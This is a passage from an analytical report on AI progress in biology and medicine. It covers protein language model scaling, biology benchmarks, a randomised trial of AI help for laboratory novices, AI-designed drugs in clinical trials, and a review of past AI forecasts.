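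Across the 154 experiments, Hou and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the model gave the amino acids in the natural protein a typical probability of about 30%, and fell when the probability was higher or lower. Near that level, ESM2 models of every size did about equally well. Increasing model size lowers accuracy indirectly, by pushing more proteins above that level.

Chance also affects how a model scores a particular protein. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of an earlier model, ESM1v, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For one protein, the typical probability assigned to the natural amino acid was 33% in one copy and 10% in another. A forecaster who knew the exact size, data and design of a future model would still not know how well it would handle a particular protein.

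Models built separately for each protein family don't perform best at intermediate probabilities, which supports the explanation. Larger models do rank mutations in viral proteins better, but this is consistent with the explanation because viruses make up little of the training data. Even large models therefore give viral proteins fairly low probabilities, in the range where ranking still improves as probability rises. If Hou and colleagues are right, larger models that learn viral proteins thoroughly should eventually get worse at ranking their mutations too.

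The decline does not necessarily mean that larger models have learned less about mutations. According to *From Likelihood to Fitness*, the probability of a sequence also reflects its ancestry and which species biologists chose to sequence, and these influences grow as models get larger. The paper proposes a correction to the scores that improves predictions. To the extent that such corrections work, the plateau comes partly from how researchers score mutations with the model, and better scoring could end it without new training. Even so, scores remain far from perfect, and Hou and colleagues found that no model on ProteinGym averages above 0.3 when ranking the 19 possible mutations at a single position.

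### Tasks on which larger models still do better

The ProGen3 models, from the company Profluent, provide the best evidence that scaling helps with proteins. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes models of up to 46 billion parameters, trained on 3.4 billion proteins. When Profluent made some of the models' new proteins in the laboratory, it found that the larger models had produced working proteins from a much wider range of families.

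The larger models also gained more from laboratory data. Researchers can continue training a protein model on measured variants so that it favors, say, the more stable ones. Fortune (2025) reports that large ProGen3 models improved much faster with this training than small ones. The 46-billion-parameter model is worse than the 3-billion-parameter model at ranking mutations from sequences alone, but it is a better starting point for a laboratory with measurements to train it on. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' explanation, since a model trained on measurements no longer has to score improbable mutations as damaging.

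EvolutionaryScale reports in *ESM Cambrian* that the information its ESM C models contain about protein structure rises predictably with training compute over several orders of magnitude. In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on a large ESM C model. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, ESMFold2 correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets in 50% of cases from single sequences alone, compared with 47% for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, which also used related sequences. Each figure has a margin of two points, so the two are about level.

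OpenAI trained a small protein model, GPT-4b micro, with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. It reported in 2025 that larger models and more data predictably improved both loss and scores on protein benchmarks. OpenAI had added related sequences and descriptions of protein function to the training data, which may be why benchmark scores kept improving as loss fell. It warned that such benchmarks are often of limited value because it is unclear whether the gains carry over to real use.

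| Task | As protein models grew |
|---|---|
| Predicting natural letters | Improved, with diminishing returns |
| Ranking mutations without laboratory data | Improved, levelled off, then declined |
| Ranking mutations after training on laboratory data | Larger ProGen3 models gained more |
| Writing working proteins from many families | Improved up to 46 billion parameters |
| Predicting structure | Improved steadily with compute |

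As models grow, performance therefore follows a different curve for each task. A forecaster who knows only that protein models will be ten times larger in two years cannot tell whether they will be better at a particular biological task, let alone when they will be good enough at it. Progress also depends on the method. For some proteins, a few hundred laboratory measurements might be enough to meet a target this month that no increase in model size would ever meet.

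### Why biological data differ from text

Much of the text on the internet explains how things work, including how to do many of the tasks people now want AI to do. Protein databases rarely record what a protein does, and they contain the sequences that survived natural selection but almost none of the variants that failed. Fournier and colleagues questioned the case for scale on these grounds in *Protein Language Models* (2024). More training on a database improves fitness predictions only if the database represents fitness accurately.

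Protein language models are biased, partly because biologists have sequenced some organisms far more than others. Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree* summarises a study in which the species a protein came from explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in its likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein. A model may therefore assign a low probability to an amino acid because the protein comes from a hot-spring bacterium, and biologists have sequenced few of those.

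The databases are also repetitive. UniRef100, a large public collection, merges only identical sequences and fragments of them, while UniRef50 groups together sequences that are at least 50% alike. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) shows that UniRef100 has grown much faster than UniRef50, so most new entries resemble old ones. For *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that repeating the usual UniRef data gave diminishing returns in one kind of model and caused another to overfit, or memorise its examples. They overcame this by adding proteins from metagenomics, the sequencing of all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater. The supply of new sequences is far from exhausted, since estimates of the number of microbial species on Earth go up to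 a trillion and biologists have sequenced very few of them.

The earlier paper *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) suggested a much lower limit. It trained models of 5 million to 650 million parameters, each on a single pass through UniRef50 data, and all of them stopped improving at a loss of about 2.4, which is equivalent to choosing at random among 11 of the 20 amino acids. After one hour of training on one chip, the 35-million-parameter model did almost as well on new proteins as models hundreds or thousands of times larger. But the models may have stopped at that loss because their training was short. The paper's formula for the best model size is also no guide to larger models, because it recommends 50 billion parameters for a budget of 10¹⁷ operations, and a model that size could process only about a thousand proteins within that budget.

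Spinner and colleagues tested the effect of data using 14 small AMPLIFY models of identical design, each trained on UniRef100 as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Performance on ProteinGym rose overall but fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences. They conclude that the models have not reached saturation, because performance still depends on the sequences added each year.

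That conclusion is plausible, though performance rose and fell over the years instead of improving steadily. Each year had only one trained model, and Hou and colleagues' comparison of ESM1v copies suggests that chance could cause some of the variation. The clearest improvement was for β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, where the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. Predictions also tended to improve for proteins with many known relatives, while those for proteins with few showed weaker trends or declined. So more sequences help, at least when they include relatives of the protein in question.

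Laboratory measurements improved predictions more than additional sequences did. For β-lactamase, a simple statistical model trained on one earlier experiment predicted later ones with a correlation of about 0.6, matching what a decade of growth in the sequence database had achieved. Across ProteinGym, training on 10% of an experiment's variants raised the average correlation from 0.38 at best to 0.52, and training on 80% raised it to about 0.68. The 0.52 and 0.68 figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the training and test sets often contained different mutations at the same position. When Spinner and colleagues tested on positions absent from the training set, more measurements still improved the predictions, but more years of sequences made no consistent difference.

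Measurements are expensive, however, and the number of possible variants is vast. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 single mutations, which one experiment can cover. It has about 16 million possible pairs of mutations, nearly seven times the number of variants in ProteinGym's main set. Experiments also cover only properties that are easy to measure, such as binding or growth. Because a laboratory has to grow the cells, it cannot check a model's answers in seconds, as developers can when they test code.

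### AlphaFold's jump

Protein structure prediction had its greatest success without a steady increase in scale. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, researchers predict the shapes of proteins that other scientists have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is comparable to a laboratory result. From 2006 to 2016, the best entries scored around 40 or less on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 on them in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 across all the proteins in the contest.

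In 2016, a forecaster who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have put accurate prediction decades away, but it took only four years. Someone who in 2018 expected the same gain again would have predicted a score in the high seventies for 2020, which was closer but still too low.

AlphaFold 2's advantage came from its design. It compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives while estimating how far apart each pair of amino acids would lie, and used each calculation to correct the other. It has about 93 million parameters, while GPT-3, released the same year, has 175 billion. Epoch AI finds that leading protein language models use about ten times the training compute of specialised models like AlphaFold.

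The new design also needed unusually high-quality data. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century and put in a public archive. A forecaster could not have told from a curve of past scores that the archive had become large enough for a better method to exploit. But a forecaster who looked at the data available for each task might have noticed that structure prediction had such an archive, unlike most of biology.

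### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists also want to predict what happens inside a cell when they switch a gene on or off. They can measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells, and several groups have trained large models on millions of these profiles, much as others trained models on proteins. In *Nature Methods* in 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five of these models, and two other deep-learning models, against deliberately simple predictions.

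In one test, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and of 124 pairs of genes together. Seven models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other pairs. All seven made larger errors than a simple rule that added the two single effects. For example, if one gene raised a measurement by 1 unit and the other by 0.5, the rule predicted 1.5. When the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene they had never seen changed, none consistently beat a linear formula, or even the average response to all the other changes. Training on measurements of cells with altered gene activity helped the linear formula more than training on large collections of unaltered cells.

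Other researchers objected to the measure of error. Most genes hardly respond to any one change, so averaging over all genes favours models that predict little or no change. Suppose a change shifts 100 of 10,000 genes by one unit each. Predicting no change at all gives a total squared error of 100. Another model predicts half the shift in each of those 100 genes and is wrong by 0.1 on each of the other 9,900. Its total squared error is 25 plus 99, or 124, so it scores worse even though it identified the genes that respond.

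In a 2025 preprint, Henry Miller, Gabriel Mejia and colleagues checked which measures could distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. Deep-learning models beat the simple baselines on the measures that could. The Arc Institute also reported in 2025 that its model State, trained partly on more than 100 million experimentally altered cells, outperformed simple baselines on large datasets.

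These results make the first verdict look too harsh, but a measure that counts only the genes that respond is too lenient. It doesn't penalise a model for predicting effects that don't occur, and a biologist who follows up every prediction would waste effort on those. Because the same models can appear either stuck or advancing depending on the measure, nobody can draw a reliable trend line for this task until researchers agree on one.

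### General models learn biology too

By late 2026, general-purpose models had begun to compete with specialised ones. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginnings of 668 obscure bacterial and archaeal proteins and asked for the next letter. Claude Fable 5.2 got it right 54% of the time, compared with 9% when the protein's letters were shuffled. This 45-point gap was larger than that of the best open protein language model tested, which was 33 points. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about as capable overall as Claude Fable 5.2, had a gap of one point. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences.

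Yet OpenAI's models are good at other protein tasks. Tu mentions a test in which GPT-6 Astra ranked variants of one human protein as well as ESM-2 did, even though Astra too was close to chance at predicting the next letter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks it tried, using only reasoning and general programming tools. One task was to build a new protein around a fragment with a fixed shape. OpenAI's internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised program, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

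General models remained clearly weak at predicting the complete structure of a protein. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the internal model, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2. At a gain of 0.11 per model, a general model would need five more steps to catch up. But researchers can already have the general model run ESMFold2, so when it could predict structures alone may matter very little to them.

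## From a capable model to a biological or medical result

Designing a protein is an early step towards a medicine. Premise 4, that the result follows once a model has the capability, covers all the later steps, up to a patient getting better. This premise is less likely to hold in biology than in software, because cells take time to grow, trials take years and most drug candidates fail.

### The predictions and their conditions

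In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, directs experiments through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, the predicted results would come between about 2031 and 2036. They include the end of most cancer, reliable treatment of nearly all infectious disease, and a doubled human lifespan.

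News reports of Amodei's forecast tend to omit its condition. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports only that he expects AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports much the same forecast, along with doubts about whether it is realistic. Yet in July 2026 Amodei said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year (IBTimes UK, *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*).

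Amodei's argument depends on a small number of major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing. He estimates that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

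The CRISPR example relies on hindsight, since CRISPR is an idea that worked. In the 1980s it was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and a brilliant researcher could have spent years on the others. The overall speed-up also depends on the rest of biology. If major discoveries supply half of all progress and only they come ten times faster, overall progress is 5.5 times faster (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), and ten years would bring 55 years' worth of progress instead of 100. Amodei thinks the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries. He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because experiments take time and many must be done in sequence.

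In April 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the years to months or even weeks. But the usual figures of ten years and billions of dollars include clinical trials and the cost of failed candidates, so most of the ten years could remain even if AI designed a molecule in a week.

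Epoch AI made a more modest forecast in *AI in 2030*. It expects models to master existing tests of desk research, meaning the reading, analysis and planning that biologists do at a computer. Studying a possible drug target should then take less time, including fewer hours in the laboratory. But a new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 will probably be ones already in trials in 2025.

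Amodei and Epoch AI disagree mainly about how long a discovery takes to reach patients. At today's typical pace, a drug candidate that enters trials in 2027 would reach patients in about 2035, near the end of Amodei's window. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get from trials to patients in about a year.

### How models do on biology tests

LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions to test practical skills such as finding results in papers, reading figures, spotting errors in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. By 2026, models were close to the maximum score on some parts and had passed human experts on others, so Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote a harder version, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks. In this version, models have to write their own answers and often have to find the right paper, file or database entry first.

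The same models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 tasks than on the older LAB-Bench tasks. Web search helped them find papers, but they still struggled to retrieve facts from specialised databases and to handle long DNA sequences exactly. A forecaster who extrapolated LAB-Bench scores would have concluded that models were about to master the desk work of biology, but even a perfect score on that test would have fallen well short of what the work requires. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 itself leaves out laboratory work, unclear goals and projects that last for weeks.

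Models have done best, relative to people, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, years before most surveyed experts had expected a model to do so well. Human virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 beat 94% of them, according to a post from METR (2026).

Novices can use some of this knowledge, at least in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many of the tests, novices with AI nearly matched or outperformed experts. The exception was a test with long written answers, on which novices did about equally well with and without AI.

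### The same question in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to test whether AI also helps novices do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

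The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. Nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter as likely or 2.6 times as likely.

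The team had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did so about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. By comparison, AI made novices about 3.4 times as accurate on the computer tasks.

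Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show than to explain in writing. People who used AI more did not do better, which suggests that lack of access was not their only obstacle.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly increase novices' success, though they probably helped a little, and that written tests may overstate how useful AI is in a laboratory. They warn against treating the result as a worst case for misuse, since models, software and users' skills have kept improving. The trial is also weak evidence against Amodei's view, because it tested novices, while he expects AI to direct robots and trained scientists. Trained scientists can often recognise a wrong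 answer and ask a better question.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that a drug could act on to treat a disease. Researchers design a candidate drug that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, a company tests it on people in three phases and then applies for approval to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

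The table's trial figures come from the FDA via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* reports the design times, which are the drug company Insilico Medicine's own figures for itself and for traditional methods.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that move on | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to a candidate for animal safety tests | 2.5–4 years | – | 12–18 months at Insilico |
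| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | several months | about 70% | More candidates pass |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works, up to several hundred patients | several months to 2 years | about 33% | No clear change |
| Phase 3: proof in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Too few results to judge |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives a 6% to 7% chance that a drug entering trials passes all three phases. Epoch AI assumes that about half of drugs fail in each phase, which gives 12.5%. Companies therefore have to start trials of about eight to sixteen candidates for each one that succeeds.

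Insilico's times imply a saving of about two years per drug, though the comparison is the company's own. Nobody has shown a similar saving in clinical trials. The table also omits much of the earlier work. Epoch AI cites a study that found a median of 28 years from the start of the research to the first human trial for drugs with a new kind of target.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

By 1 March 2026, companies had started human trials of 129 drugs that AI had helped to find or design, according to an analysis that Heffernan cites. The table shows how far some of the leading projects had got by late 2026.

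| Project | Part played by AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lirafugratinib, for a bile-duct cancer | Machine learning, combined with other computation and experiments | FDA approval on 23 September 2026 |
| Zasocitinib, from Takeda | Machine learning, combined with physics-based simulation | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | AI found the target and designed the molecule, according to Insilico | Phase 3 since September 2026 |
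| Isomorphic Labs' candidates | AI design | Not yet in human trials in mid-November 2026 |

Whether AI has already produced an approved drug depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count, and there is no agreed threshold. AIAIAI.FYI reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, so it does not count lirafugratinib, which the FDA had approved a month earlier. A forecast of "the first AI drug" that doesn't define the term could come true in 2026 under one definition but not until 2030 under another.

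Rentosertib has the best claim to the label, and testing it is taking much longer than designing it did. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, which it announced in early 2021. In a Phase 2 trial that mainly tested safety, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The Phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts if all goes well. On that schedule, testing would take about nine years, compared with a year and a half for design.

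Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis founded and runs, has taken longer than he expected to reach human trials. In 2025 he said its drugs would be in trials by the end of that year, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in funding that November, it still had only preclinical results, from before any tests in people.

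AI-designed drugs pass Phase 1 somewhat more often than other drugs. A small 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% passed, and the analysis of 129 drugs found that 77.8% did, compared with the FDA's usual 70%. This may be partly because AI companies choose well-understood targets. In Phase 2, where companies first get good evidence of whether a drug works, the 2024 analysis found a success rate of about 40%, no better than for other drugs. Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, agrees that AI has not yet raised success rates overall, and says too few AI-designed drugs have finished late-stage development.

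AI could therefore help most in Phase 2. If pass rates in the later phases stay the same, raising the Phase 1 rate from 70% to 77.8% would produce only a ninth more approved drugs, while doubling the Phase 2 rate would produce twice as many. The Nobel laureate chemist Michael Levitt told an audience in Shanghai that researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients. A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still fail to treat the disease if the target was the wrong one.

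### Why faster research tools did not bring cheaper drugs

Drug research became less productive for decades even as its tools improved rapidly. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades, computing power grew exponentially and chemists learned to make and test far more molecules. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell even faster than computing power grew, from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later.

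Scannell and colleagues proposed several causes. New drugs have to improve on effective older ones, which are now cheap. Regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies also spent heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against isolated targets, assuming this would identify drugs that worked in patients.

An invented example shows why screening more molecules can help less than expected. Suppose one molecule in 1,000 would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 80% of those but also 5% of the rest. The table compares the effects of screening ten times as many molecules and of making the test more accurate instead.

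| Screening method | Molecules tested | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 10,000 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Ten times as many molecules | 100,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| A tenth as many false passes | 10,000 | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The larger screen turns up more good molecules but doesn't help the company tell which ones they are, and testing them in human trials is the expensive part. A more accurate laboratory test improves the odds of every trial. Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in 2016 that even a small gain in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in screening speed. AI could therefore repeat the disappointment if it mainly supplies more candidates, or reverse it if it predicts which ones will work.

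Drugs approved per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose somewhat, partly because companies had better genetic evidence about which targets to choose. Someone who extended Eroom's law in 2010 would have been too pessimistic.

### What faster research does to the total time

Suppose a drug takes ten years, of which three are research and seven are trials and approval. If AI makes the research s times as fast, the total becomes

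total time = 3/s + 7.

If a tenfold gain in capability made research ten times as fast, the wait would fall to 0.3 + 7 = 7.3 years, a cut of only 27%, and even instant research would leave seven years.

| Change | Research | Trials and approval | Total | Three attempts in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Research ten times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
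| Research ten times as fast, trials and approval twice as fast | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| Research ten times as fast, trials and approval in one year | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

The last column matters because researchers often learn from a failed trial what to try next. Amodei assumes that a treatment needs "a few tries" and that each takes about a year from end to end. Three attempts would fit easily into his five to ten years, but only one would fit if trials and approval still take seven years.

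The calculation depends on how much of the work counts as research. For a new kind of target, the whole path might take 36 years, based on Epoch AI's figures of 28 years before the first trial and eight years after it. Making the first part ten times as fast would cut the total by 70%, to 10.8 years. That is probably too optimistic, since scientists spent some of the 28 years waiting for experiments or for others to invent a necessary tool. Even so, AI could save far more time on diseases that nobody understands yet than on those with a known target.

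Developing more drugs each year does not shorten the time each one takes. If laboratories start ten times as many good candidates in 2027, patients will see no change until about 2034, when ten times as many drugs will begin to arrive each year. Amodei's forecast relies on this kind of parallel work, which requires ten times as many trials and the patients, doctors and money to run them. Epoch AI estimates that trials take about half of the industry's research spending, so running ten times as many at the same cost each would multiply the whole research budget by 5.5.

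### Better candidates

Developers might shorten the seven years, or spend fewer of them on drugs that fail, in several ways. The most valuable would be to send better drugs into trials. If each of the three phases has a 50% pass rate, 12.5% of candidates get through all three. If the pass rate were 70%, 34% would get through, so companies would get 2.7 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates, even if each trial took as long as before.

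Human genetics provides good evidence that selecting better drug targets improves the odds of success in trials. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic studies had linked their target to the disease. AI might find more such links, but the Phase 2 results so far do not show that it has.

A drug with a strong effect also needs fewer patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual level of significance, a simple trial needs about

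n = 16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation between patients. A weak effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, and a strong one of 0.8 requires only 25. Amodei makes the same point in words, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work.

He is right about the size of trials, but trials also take time. The patients in the rentosertib trial have to take the drug for 52 weeks however well it works. Detecting rare harms also requires many patients. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

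### Automated laboratories

Robots can run experiments day and night, and an AI model can plan the next batch as soon as the results arrive. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, working with an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. This is evidence that a model can improve a biological process through its own experiments, without a novice carrying them out.

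The reactions in that project finish quickly and produce results a machine can measure, so they resemble the verifiable tasks on which AI has advanced fastest. Automation helps less when the biology is slow. If cells divide once a day, a robot can grow a thousand dishes at once, but an experiment that needs ten divisions still takes ten days. A laboratory robot also cannot shorten a year of treatment. Automated laboratories could greatly shorten the three years of research in the example but do little to shorten the other seven.

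### Earlier markers of success

Regulators can shorten trials by accepting an early sign of benefit in place of the outcome patients care about. The FDA approved lirafugratinib because tumours shrank in 46% of the 116 patients in a trial with no comparison group, before knowing whether patients lived longer. Measuring the amount of virus in the blood similarly helped HIV drugs reach patients quickly in the 1990s.

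A drug can also improve a marker without helping patients. In a trial that began in the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. A more recent study of cancer drugs that received accelerated FDA approval from 2013 to 2017 found that fewer than half had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life after more than five years.

Amodei considers reliable markers especially important for drugs against ageing, because a trial that waits for people to die of old age could last decades. Insilico has reported that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements of the body. Nobody has shown that lowering a person's score on such a clock lengthens their life, and finding out would take the long trials that the clocks are meant to replace. AI could analyse existing health records to find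 better markers, but only for treatments and outcomes that those records already contain.

### Changed rules

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that the usual timetable is partly a choice. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines within a year, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two months. Governments paid for factories before they knew the vaccines worked, and companies ran trial phases in parallel.

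But researchers also had advantages in the pandemic that they lack with most diseases. They already knew which viral protein to target, and so many people were catching Covid-19 that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 volunteers recorded the 170 cases it needed within months. For a disease that progresses slowly, changing the rules would not produce the same data that quickly. Faster approval also means accepting more uncertainty about harm, which voters and regulators may tolerate more readily for a cancer drug than for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

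Some results can avoid most of the pipeline. In the spring of 2020, British hospitals tested existing drugs on Covid-19 patients in a very simple trial called RECOVERY. Within about three months, its organisers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid used for decades, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Doctors could prescribe it the same day. Epoch AI notes that AI systems have already suggested new uses for existing drugs. If one of those suggestions proves right, it could help patients years before any molecule that AI designs from scratch, and it could come from a model far weaker than the one Amodei describes.

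## How dated forecasts have fared

Predictions about curing disease will take years to check, but the dates of many other AI forecasts have already passed. Forecasts of a measure, such as a time horizon or a benchmark score, depended only on how fast the measure would grow. Forecasts of a milestone, such as driverless taxis, also depended on what the milestone would require.

Julian Schrittwieser made two forecasts in his September 2025 essay. He expected models to handle an eight-hour working day by the middle of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed that length on METR's scale a few months early, in February. He also expected a model to match experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and whether that has come true depends on the evidence used. GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals in about 71% of comparisons on the OpenAI test he had relied on in December 2025, a year ahead of his date,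 but no model had met the standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own jobs by November 2026.

### Forecasts of the measure

Ajeya Cotra forecast on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The forecast was close to pure trend extrapolation. The best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year would bring that to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the figure because recent growth looked faster.

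Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) gave up the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's data at least some of the time, so it seemed implausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

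A time horizon of 12 hours in February grows to about 32 hours by December even if it doubles only every seven months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, it reaches about 80 hours by December and passes 24 hours in late May, seven months ahead of Cotra's forecast. Nobody can measure such horizons precisely, but Benjamin Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, a figure Naam reproduces. Cotra's median was therefore very probably too low, though the forecast's range may have been wide enough.

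At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found the arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling and thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August. He based the forecast on a judgment about how much labs would gain from much more reinforcement learning, not on a fitted trend. GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 2.3 hours on the task suite METR used at the time, and models took another six months to reach eight hours.

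In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 210 historically. Progress had sped up less than he expected, so he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He predicted a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years, but progress has so far been faster than that. According to thezvi, Greenblatt also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic is about two times.

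Two forecasters are a small sample. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

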